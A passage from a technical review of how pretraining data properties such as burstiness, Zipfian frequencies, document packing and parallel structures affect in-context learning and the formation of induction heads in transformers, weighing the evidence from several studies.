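Burstiness is the tendency of an item to recur several times in one context and to be absent from most others. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times in the context, so the model can copy its label. The model can also use in-weights learning, answering from associations stored in its weights during training. A second character also appears three times, so the model cannot just pick the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the eight characters are drawn at random from 1,600, so they include the query's character only about 0.5% of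 the time. The rest of the time, the model has to rely on in-weights learning.

Chan and colleagues test in-context learning on characters that were absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. They compare only the model's scores for those two labels, so chance accuracy is 50%. Their test of in-weights learning has the same form as the non-bursty sequence, and chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600.

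Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with about 830,000 parameters. As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the models got better at learning in context and worse at remembering labels. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. So did a further increase to 12,800, which they reached by rotating and flipping the images. Using all 20 drawings of each character, instead of one, also tended to favour in-context learning.

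Competition between two strategies, copying and memorising, would explain these effects. Copying solves nearly all bursty sequences, whatever the number of characters. Memorising takes longer with 12,800 characters than with 100, and longer still when every character has 20 different drawings.

Language models do both, however, and in these experiments the characters were all equally common. Chan and colleagues therefore tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the $x$-th most common character has probability

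$$p(x)\propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}} .$$

When $\alpha=0$, all characters were equally common, and the model learned only in context. When the distribution was strongly skewed, the model memorised the common characters but lost in-context learning. At $\alpha=1$, it did well at both memorising and learning in context. At that value, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters account for about 29% of occurrences, so memorising them is useful, while each of the other characters is rare.

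Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on the training regime. When they compared the model's scores for all labels, few-shot accuracy at $\alpha=1$ was relatively low, though still above chance, because the model answered less often with a label from the context.

One of their other conclusions does not carry over to a second testbed. In their experiments, recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance on the in-context test, but an LSTM did better than a transformer on the hidden-Markov corpus of Xie and colleagues.

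### What synthetic data assume

Text does have the two properties in question. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) builds both into its own synthetic data, on the grounds that word frequencies have a long tail and that documents tend to mention a concept several times or not at all. But the character sequences and the regression testbed also have properties that prose lacks:

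| Synthetic data | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|
| Inputs and labels alternate in a fixed format | Nothing marks which word is an input and which is an answer |
| Each sequence has one task | A page may define a term, list dates and report a conversation |
| The experimenter draws examples independently | Each sentence depends on the ones before it |
| The context contains the answer or determines it | The next word is often new and only loosely constrained |

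Chan and colleagues' non-bursty sequences are a partial exception to the last row, since their contexts rarely contain the answer. Chan and colleagues also compute the training loss only on the query's label, unlike in next-token pretraining. Within-class variation has no exact equivalent in language, because every occurrence of a token has the same input embedding. The closest equivalent is probably synonyms, which are different tokens with similar meanings. Chan and colleagues suggest trying symbolic inputs, next-token prediction and words whose meaning depends on context next.

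Later synthetic work supports the idea that repetition helps. In a toy in-context task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repeating items within a context made in-context learning emerge up to four times sooner, and repeating them across training sequences made it emerge up to twice as soon. Too much repetition produced strategies that failed on data without repetition. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness works by placing related items closer together, so the model has less distance to search. If so, the benefit should also appear in prose, where the items are words and the format is irregular, but their explanation is a hypothesis about a toy model.

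### Searching a corpus for helpful passages

Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, started from a finished language model, Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion parameters. They looked for passages in its pretraining data that would improve its few-shot accuracy. For each passage $w$, they computed

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pretraining}}(w),\;\nabla_\theta L_{\text{few-shot}}\big),$$

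where $L_{\text{few-shot}}$ is the model's loss on the answers to few-shot prompts. A high value means that training on the passage would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the prompts. They searched 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of OPT's data, and selected up to 2,000. They then trained OPT briefly on the selection, and on an equal number of random passages for comparison.

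| Task used for both search and test | Selected passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| AG News (topics) | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Story Cloze (coherent endings) | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| SMS Spam | 64.7% | 46.6% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| TweetQA (checking answers) | 61.3% | 61.3% |

The selected passages helped on four of the six tasks. On most tasks they gave no gain when the prompt had no examples, so the benefit seems specific to in-context learning. The comparison somewhat favors the selected passages, though, because Han and colleagues report the best of up to five rounds of selection but average the results for random passages over five draws.

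The helpful passages contained more rare words than random passages did, as expected from the results with handwritten characters. Adding context from far back also improved predictions of their tokens less, which Han and colleagues take to mean that the passages are hard to model. The helpful passages were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random passages were.

The extra training is an experiment, so it supports a causal claim about the selected passages as a group. The claim about rare words is only correlational, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because the passages may differ from random ones in many other ways. The method also identifies only passages that improve in-context learning in an already trained model, and different passages may have helped the model acquire the ability.

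### One statistic, two opposite readings

Han and colleagues used the Zipf coefficient of each passage to measure its share of rare words. They ranked the passage's tokens by frequency, plotted log frequency against log rank and took the steepness of the best-fitting line. The helpful passages had lower coefficients, meaning flatter distributions, which Han and colleagues describe as lower burstiness with more rare words. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same statistic but treats a low coefficient as a sign of higher burstiness, citing Han and colleagues.

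Neither reading is right in general. Take three passages of twelve tokens each:

| Passage | Zipf coefficient | Bursty word |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve different words | 0 | None |
| "the" four times, "enzyme" four times, four other words once | 0.95 | "enzyme" |
| "the" eight times, four other words once | 1.23 | None |

The lowest and highest coefficients both belong to passages without a burst. A word is bursty when it occurs more often in some contexts than in others, so a statistic computed from one passage cannot capture burstiness. The word "the" is not bursty, however often it occurs in a passage, because it is common in every other passage too.

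There are better measures of burstiness. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues count how many training sequences contain each token. If two tokens have the same total frequency, the one that appears in fewer sequences is burstier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adapts burstiness to language modelling by measuring how frequently and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens repeat within a context. It then varies this frequency and reliability in training data built from natural statistics of such pairs.

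### Packing documents into training sequences

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a direct test because they changed the training data and trained models from scratch. Pretraining sequences have a fixed length, so developers usually fill each one with several unrelated documents. When processing a recipe, for example, the model can then attend to computer code that precedes it. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, varied only how they combined documents, and measured few-shot accuracy on seven text-classification datasets.

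| Packing | Coefficient, 2,048 tokens | Accuracy | Coefficient, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2.122 | 63.5% | 1.976 | 62.4% |
| Documents from one source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 1.951 | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% | 1.925 | 69.5% |
| No attention between documents | 2.119 | 70.5% | 1.952 | 71.2% |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises as the coefficient falls. Rare words were also more concentrated when similar documents were packed together, as measured by the count of sequences per token. This is weaker evidence that burstiness helps than it appears, because models that could not attend across document boundaries scored more than five points higher than models trained on documents from one source, with almost the same coefficient. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the correlation with burstiness could come from less distraction by irrelevant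 text.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not fully separate the two causes. A model that can attend only within a document effectively has that document as its context, and a rare word is more concentrated in individual documents than in random mixtures of them. Blocking attention between documents may therefore both remove distractions and increase burstiness, even though the coefficient stays the same.

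The evidence that packing has an effect is causal, but it comes from single training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation between runs. The reported spread in accuracy only measures variation across prompt examples. The evidence for the role of burstiness is correlational. Both successful methods also bring text closer to the assumption of one task per sequence, either by making neighbouring documents more alike or by preventing the model from using one document when predicting another.

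### Removing parallel structures

Burstiness concerns repeated items, but few-shot prompts repeat a relation between different items. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for that kind of repetition in ordinary text. In a made-up example, a passage contains "the 2019 harvest fell by 4%" and, a few paragraphs later, "the 2021 catch fell by 9%". The phrases share a template, so they are a little like two examples of one task.

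To find such pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 Small. Let $x_1$ be the last token of the earlier phrase and $c_1$ the text before it, and let $x_2$ and $c_2$ be the same for the later phrase. They took one training step on the earlier phrase and measured how much the later one became easier to predict:

$$w'=w+\eta\,\nabla_w\log p(x_1\mid c_1;w),\qquad \text{score}=\log p(x_2\mid c_2;w')-\log p(x_2\mid c_2;w).$$

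In practice, they trained on 128 earlier phrases at once to save time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones. The phrases in the pairs they found were 343 tokens apart on average. Some pairs repeated a phrase or shared grammar or text layout, while others had less obvious relations, such as a basketball player followed by his position.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one in the highest-scoring pairs, and continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples per prompt. Here are the results for two of the models, in percentage points above chance:

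| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) | GPT-2 Large (744 million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Random tokens | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, except parallel structures | 28.1 | 37.6 |
| Parallel structures, except repeated word pairs | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| All parallel structures | 16.7 | 24.3 |

Chen and colleagues report that removing parallel structures reduced in-context learning performance by a relative 51.1% on average across all four models, compared with 1.5% for replacing the same number of random tokens. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, models from both conditions did about equally well, so removing parallel structures had damaged their ability to use examples in a prompt rather than their ability to do the tasks.

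Compared with unaltered text, the loss was about 71% in the smallest model, 52% in GPT-2 Medium and 37–38% in the two largest models, the bigger of which has 1.6 billion parameters. The effect is still large at that size, but it may not be as large in models hundreds of times larger.

The experiment is causal, but it does more than remove parallel structures. Putting a random token at the end of a familiar template trains the model not to rely on templates. Chen and colleagues chose this method because GPT-2 could already learn in context and they wanted it to unlearn the ability. The result shows that misleading parallels can destroy in-context learning, but not whether a new model would fail to develop it without parallels. Chen and colleagues leave that question open because training from scratch was too expensive.

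Exact repetition seems to explain only part of in-context learning. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counts repeated word sequences in 50 million tokens from Wikipedia and two web corpora, and argues that exact copies are important for stable in-context learning. Repetition rates differ considerably between the sources, but the count does not test whether copies affect in-context learning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, replacing only the parallels that were *not* repeated word pairs still reduced in-context accuracy by 37.9%. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8%, although the text still contained all its exact copies. Consistent with this, Şahin and colleagues trained a language model with little reward for copying, and its few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks hardly fell.

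### Training text without pairs

If parallel structures matter, the arrangement of words should matter as well as how often they recur. Wibisono and Wang tested this with small artificial corpora that have no input–label format. In one corpus, countries could appear with their capitals or their three-letter Olympic codes. A capital could be anywhere relative to its country, but a code always came directly after the country. They trained a five-layer transformer on this corpus, then prompted it with either country–capital or country–code pairs. With one to five examples, accuracy on codes was between 77% and 100%, but on capitals it never exceeded 34%. The transformer apparently learned a relation in a form it could use only when the training text arranged the words as the prompt did.

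Two of their proofs describe cases where in-context learning fails completely, for any model that reaches the lowest possible training loss. In the first, every training sentence consists of a word, four unrelated words and then the first word's partner. Given the prompt "France Paris Japan Tokyo Italy", the model answers "Paris", because it has learned that the sixth word is always the partner of the first. In the second, each block of three items in the training sentences ends by repeating its first item, as in *aba cdc efe*. Given *abb cdd ef*, the model answers *e* instead of *f*, however many examples of the new pattern come first.

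Whether stray words prevent in-context learning can depend on where they fall. Wibisono and Wang trained one-layer transformers on sentences of the form *abacdc*. When they inserted three stray tokens together, leaving *aba* and *cdc* intact, the best version was 100% accurate on new prompts. When they inserted a single stray token at a random place before the end, accuracy was between 0 and 10%. The low accuracy is partly an artifact of the design. Every training sentence in that setup contains exactly one stray token, so a model that has seen five clean tokens should predict a stray one next.

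Natural text doesn't have rules this rigid, and Llama 2 can name capitals from examples. This is probably because a large corpus presents countries and capitals in varied ways, including phrases like "Paris, the capital of France" and tables that list countries beside their capitals. The failures still show that frequent co-occurrence doesn't guarantee in-context learning in a transformer, even when the words in the corpus are bursty.

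### Examples that depend on one another

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, keep the regression testbed but drop the assumption that examples are independent. In their prompts, inputs close together resemble one another, as neighbouring sentences do. For linear attention, they derive how many independent examples $\ell$ correlated ones are worth:

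$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell .$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all examples, including itself, averaged over the examples. If the examples are independent, $k_2=1$ and the effective number of examples equals the actual number. If neighbouring examples have a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.61 with each further step, $k_2$ is about 2.16. With a noise variance of 0.1, 100 such examples are as informative as about 49 independent ones.

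The formula assumes that the query is unrelated to the examples. Error fell when the query resembled the most recent examples, modestly for linear attention and much more for the softmax attention that language models use, probably because softmax can put most of its weight on the most relevant examples.

Theories built on linear attention, including the gradient-descent construction, leave out an advantage that softmax attention has on ordered data such as text. However, the formula holds only for weak correlations, and Letey and colleagues did not test language models.

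### Does a testbed have to resemble text?

One can reply that synthetic data were not meant to resemble prose. Chan and colleagues tested whether in-context learning can arise without training designed to produce it. Their models learned to use labels for characters they had never seen, and burstiness and a large number of rare classes were sufficient for this. On this view, text has the same two properties, and its other differences from synthetic data matter only if one of them prevents those properties from producing in-context learning.

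The reply is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not establish that the finding holds for language models. The experiment shows that burstiness is sufficient in a set-up that includes alternating pairs and a loss on the final label alone. Wibisono and Wang's results show that the arrangement of the data can determine whether in-context learning succeeds, so experiments on irregular text are needed to establish whether burstiness is still sufficient there.

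In-context learning can also have more than one sufficient cause. Chan and colleagues report that it emerged in their transformers only when the data had both burstiness and many rare classes. But Xie and colleagues' models learned in context from a corpus with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, which is too small for a long tail of rare items. In language models, the ability could come from rare, bursty words, consistent topics within a document, parallel structures, or a mixture that differs between tasks.

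To isolate the effect of burstiness, one could train models from scratch on documents that differ in how concentrated their rare words are but match in source, length, overall word frequencies and number of parallel structures. Attention would have to stop at document boundaries so that packing could not affect the result. None of the studies of real text has done this.

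## Whether induction heads form abruptly in large-scale pretraining

Training data can determine both whether and when an ability appears. In small language models, induction heads seem to form abruptly, and researchers have proposed several toy theories to explain why. It is harder to tell whether this also happens in larger models, because public checkpoints are often far apart and the timing of the change depends on which score is used.

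### The jump in token-loss difference

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the loss curve. For the large models, this window covers perhaps 1–2% of training.

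The models' predictions changed as one would expect if they had learned to copy. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the jump. The large models had only 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues also trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, apart from a few small models with a different dataset, so the shared window is weaker evidence than it would be from 34 independent runs. They also suggest a possible common cause. Models may learn at this point to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

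Their interventions are mostly on small models. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form moves the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
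| Ablating the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |

Ablating every head in turn required too much compute for the large models. The compute needed grows as model size to the power of 1.33, so a model 100 times larger needs about 460 times as much.

The jump in the standard score may also be limited to copying, since it disappeared when Şahin and colleagues left out the tokens that copying could predict. A jump in this score is therefore not evidence that few-shot learning arises suddenly.

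### Why a toy model jumps

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) explains the sudden fall in loss as the result of several sub-circuits that must all be in place, since each is of little use without the others. Suppose a model's success depends on the product of the strengths of three sub-circuits. If all three strengths are 0.1, a small increase in one raises the product by only 0.01 times that increase. If all three are 0.5, the same increase is multiplied by 0.25. Training therefore makes almost no visible progress at first and then speeds up sharply.

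Muşat and colleagues analyze a minimal case, a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. The model sees $N$ item–label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. For items with $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, but Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change these in only 19 independent ways, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. The proof assumes exact gradients over the whole data distribution and data with no preferred direction.

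Of these 19 quantities, three make up the induction head:

- $\alpha$, how strongly each label attends to the item before it;
- $\beta$, how strongly the query attends to the label whose item matches;
- $\gamma$, how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

The loss fell as the three parameters grew. When only these three were trained, training followed almost the same course, slightly faster. According to Muşat and colleagues, *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2023) had already described an induction head with three equivalent parameters. Their contribution is to derive the parameters from gradient descent.

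The three always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Before training, attention returns an average over the whole context, in which the right label has a weight of about $1/N$. $\gamma$ grows from this weak signal, which takes time proportional to $N$. The query can then start to match the right label, but only through the small amount of each item that untrained attention copies to its label. The signal for $\beta$ is therefore only about $1/N^2$, and $\beta$ takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ grows quickly, so the whole head takes time proportional to $N^2$. This result also assumes that only the three quantities can change, that all input vectors are perpendicular, and that the query always repeats the last item.

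The predicted order may not hold in language models. $\alpha$ need not come last, because attention to the previous token is useful before any induction head exists, for example to complete a word from its last two tokens.

### Predicting when the heads form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the time of formation in models trained on ordinary text. The study trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, varying the number of sequences per update (the batch size $B$) and the number of tokens per sequence (the context length $C$). It added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models. The number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $n$ before induction heads start to form are

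$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad n=U\,B\,C=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

The table compares the formula with the average of three runs for four settings:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula is right to within about a third, which is useful over such a wide range. In cross-validation, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates for models left out of the fit. This is a better test than the study's reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. Both token counts are updates multiplied by $BC$, which varies about 4,000-fold among the models, so much of that correlation is automatic.

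The formula predicts that increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences would cut the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 40%, but the measured cut was about 16%. The formula may therefore predict formation too early for models trained with still larger batches.

Model size had no measurable effect on when induction heads formed once batch size and context length were known. This agrees with the common window that Olsson and colleagues found. Above 350 million parameters, however, the evidence comes entirely from the Pythia models, which all use the same batch size and context length. This evidence shows that size matters little in that one setting, but the exponents for batch size and context length come from much smaller models.

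The formula also explains why the token count at which induction heads start to form in one training run is a poor guide to the count in another. They should start to form after about 46 million tokens with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, but after about 820 million tokens (about 390 updates) with Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

### Longer contexts slow the toy model and speed up the language model

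In the toy law, doubling the context length quadruples the training time, which corresponds to the number of updates at a fixed learning rate. In the fitted formula, doubling it instead reduces the number of updates before induction heads form by 35%. Each update then processes twice as many tokens, so the heads form after 30% more tokens.

Both can be right, because a longer context has different effects in the two settings. In the toy task, each sequence has one query and one relevant pair, so a longer context only adds distractors. In text, it also adds predictions to learn from and more repeated word pairs. The study's explanation for its result is that these two benefits outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer context. It also cites *The emergence of sparse attention*, which found later formation with longer contexts in a synthetic recall task, as the toy law predicts.

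So the part of the toy account that may transfer is the effect of harder search with everything else fixed. Testing this in a language model would require lengthening the context without changing the number of tokens per update or the amount of repetition. The fitted formula doesn't separate the effects of these three factors.

### Repetition changes how steep the rise is

The same study also measured how text statistics affect induction heads. It defines frequency as the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability as the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

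The study trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed unless the reliability was 0.1 or 0.2, but at a reliability of 0.1 they did not form at any frequency. The shape of the word-frequency distribution made a difference only near the boundary between settings where induction heads formed and settings where they didn't, although it had mattered greatly in Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters.

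The study varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated word pair. More repetition made the score rise more steeply. It had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began, but the study used too few models to rule out a moderate effect. The training text therefore affects how abruptly induction heads form, at least in a two-layer model with a context of 64 tokens.

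The study fitted three straight segments to each model's curve and dated the start of formation to the point where the first two meet. A slow, steady rise would also yield such a point, so the formula itself is not evidence that induction heads form abruptly.

### How a measurement can create or hide a jump

Suppose one head's attention to the correct token rises by a steady 20 percentage points per billion training tokens. The third column is that attention divided by the average attention to 200 other positions. The last column is based on the assumption that the model copies each token correctly with a probability equal to the head's attention to the correct token.

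| Tokens (billions) | Attention to the right token | Ratio to other positions | Chance of copying ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 | about 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 86 | about 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 200 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 70% | 467 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 1,800 | 35% |

If an induction head is defined as any head with a ratio above 50, one appears suddenly between 1 and 2 billion tokens. If the model is judged by its ability to copy ten tokens, it changes suddenly between 4 and 5 billion tokens. With checkpoints only at 1 and 5 billion tokens, the attention itself seems to jump from 10% to 90%.

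Averaging across heads can instead make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten heads each switch instantly from 0 to 90%, one every billion tokens, their average rises steadily by 9 points per billion. The best head's score, which is used in the formula for emergence time, jumps at the first switch and then stays flat.

Accuracy can also lag behind other scores for the same behaviour. If the correct token moves from last place among 50,257 candidates to second place, accuracy is still zero. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* compares scores in a GPT-2-style model, where accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose slightly later than attention to the right token.

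### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares checkpoints of three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks. According to Xu, Pythia was trained on The Pile and the other two on DCLM, a web corpus. The comparison uses about ten checkpoints each for Pythia and OLMo, and eight for OLMoE.

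Xu's induction score is a ratio like the one in the table, and Xu classifies a head as an induction head if it scores above 50. The study also counts the heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text, the attention sink.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more induction heads by | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion (first checkpoint) |
| Half of all heads attend to the first token by | 300 billion (last checkpoint) | 264 billion | 419 billion |

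From the OLMo and OLMoE columns, Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier, in tokens, than attention to the first token, and that these are two separate transitions. The claim that induction heads form earlier depends on the choice of milestones, since three induction heads are a much lower bar than half of all heads attending mainly to the first token. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, 3.5% of heads already attended mainly to the first token. In Pythia, both kinds of head appeared at the same checkpoint. Only OLMo shows a clear order, with no first-token heads at 23 billion tokens, but Xu's figures for OLMo conflict. Xu reports three induction heads at that point and none lost later, but also says the last of OLMo's three final induction heads passed the threshold only at the end of training.

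Attention to the first token jumped in only one of the three models, OLMo. The share of OLMo's heads that attend to it rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. The rise was gradual in Pythia and in OLMoE, where the share went from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion and 75.8% at the end. OLMo's jump took at most 147 billion tokens, nearly 60 times the width of the window that Olsson and colleagues found. On a logarithmic scale, though, the two are about equally abrupt, because the number of training tokens roughly doubled during each.

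For induction heads, OLMo and OLMoE provide little evidence either way. Their first checkpoints, at 2 and 20 billion tokens, probably come after the change has begun, and the OLMo-2 checkpoints that Gao and Gao used also start too late. Pythia has earlier ones, and its strongest final induction head developed as follows:

| Tokens (billions) | Induction score |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 |
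| 1.07 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 181.6 |

A sixfold increase in training tokens separates the checkpoints that scored 3.9 and 171.8, so these checkpoints alone cannot distinguish a sudden rise from a fairly gradual one. A separate check of the score's noise level includes a checkpoint between them, at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where the best head in Pythia 1B already scored 125. If the score compares the right token with about 200 others, attention to the right token rose from roughly 2% to 38% within a doubling of training, although the two scores may belong to different heads. The timing also fits the formula, which puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens.

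This is decent evidence that the abrupt formation of induction heads extends to a billion-parameter model. However, it comes from one training run, and a rise within one doubling of training could still have been a steady climb over about 500 updates. To find out whether it was sudden or steady, someone would need to retrain such a model and save it every few updates in that range.

Before the same head's induction score rose, its outputs spread over more directions. Xu measured the effective number of directions as 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens and 27 at 0.54 billion. That would fit the idea that parts of the circuit develop before they are useful together. But the number also rises in heads with other functions, so the increase may have nothing to do with induction.

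### An early ability with changing heads

The heads that do the copying can change after the ability has formed. In each of the three models, only about a third of the induction heads found at either the first checkpoint with any or the final checkpoint were present at both. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

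A head with a low induction score can still contribute. Xu ablated the heads that had lost their induction scores. In Pythia, ablating them reduced accuracy on a copying task by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but did no harm at the end of training, by which time they attended to the first token. In OLMoE, one of the two heads that had once scored highest instead came to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which seems to help other heads find what followed it. Ablating that head alone still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop because the final model was right only 4–5% of the time.

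Yin and Steinhardt found a related change, in which heads with high induction scores early in training later become function-vector heads. Tracing a finished model's induction heads back through training can therefore give the wrong date for the ability's first appearance. One of OLMo's three final induction heads scored 1 early in training and reached 56 only at the end, trillions of tokens after other heads had begun to copy.

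## Whether in-context learning fades with longer training

In language models, a head can stop copying while other heads keep in-context learning working. In some small models, in-context learning itself disappears, a pattern called transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by extending an earlier experiment with handwritten characters. The original study by Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 training steps, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

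Every training sequence in these runs was bursty, so the model could either copy the query's label from the context or recall it from its weights. Accuracy on the test of in-context learning rose, peaked after the point where the earlier study had stopped training, and then fell, while the training loss kept falling throughout. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some contexts lacked the query's character, which made copying impossible on those sequences. In the new runs, it faded even though copying could solve every training sequence.

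Fifty million steps is a lot of training on 1,600 characters, since each character would be the query about 31,000 times even with only one sequence per step.

### What slows the decline

| Change to the model or data | Peak in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as steep |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters (1,600 to 12,800) | Higher | Gentler |
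| Zipfian frequencies with exponent 1 | Reached much later | Gentler |
| Wider residual stream | Higher | Gentler |

With a Zipf exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, was the most effective remedy. At moderate strength it kept in-context learning from fading for as long as Singh and colleagues trained, but the regularised models learned little or nothing in their weights. Language models clearly learn both in context and in their weights, so the regularised models do not reproduce their behaviour.

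The penalty helped when it applied only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when it applied only to attention. Earlier work had located stored facts in feed-forward layers, so this result suggests that in-context learning fades because memorising competes with it. The effect of width also supports this explanation. When the data allowed only one strategy, a wider residual stream helped memorising but did not consistently help in-context learning. In-context learning therefore probably declines more gently in wide models because the two strategies compete less.

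In their experiment closest to language modeling, Singh and colleagues replaced the pictures with token embeddings from LLaMA, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. In-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner than with pictures. The training sequences were still pairs of items and labels, so the resulting model was not a language model.

### The strategy that takes over

One result was odd. The models answered every training sequence correctly, yet their accuracy on the test of in-weights learning rose very slowly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced this to a hybrid strategy. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks on 12,800 characters, with two labeled characters and a query per sequence. In this made-up version of their tests, the training labels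 of K and M are 417 and 52:

| Test | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | K 0, M 1 | K | 0 |
| In-weights learning | T 1203, M 52 | K | 417 |
| Hybrid | T 417, M 52 | K | 417 |
| Flipped labels | K 52, M 417 | K | 52 from the context, 417 from training |

At the end of training, the model scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where chance is 50%, but barely above chance on the in-weights test. It had memorised K's label but could use that knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere in the context. On flipped labels, the model followed the context at first, and the hybrid strategy gradually took over between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By then, each character had been the query about 1,600 times.

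Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which find a label in the context and copy it to the output. The strategies differ only in the first layer. For in-context learning, each label attends to the character before it, as in an induction circuit. In the hybrid strategy, each label attends to itself, and the model matches the query directly to the label. Replacing each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training hardly changed behaviour, except at the very start of training.

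Because the strategies share heads, learning one also helps the model learn the other. The model learned very slowly on data where labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning worked. It learned quickly on the same data when its second layer was taken from a finished ordinary run. In-context learning therefore emerges more easily when it is not the only strategy available. But it never emerged in models that had already fully learned the hybrid strategy, so it has to emerge early.

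Singh and colleagues (2025) summarise the interaction in a toy loss:

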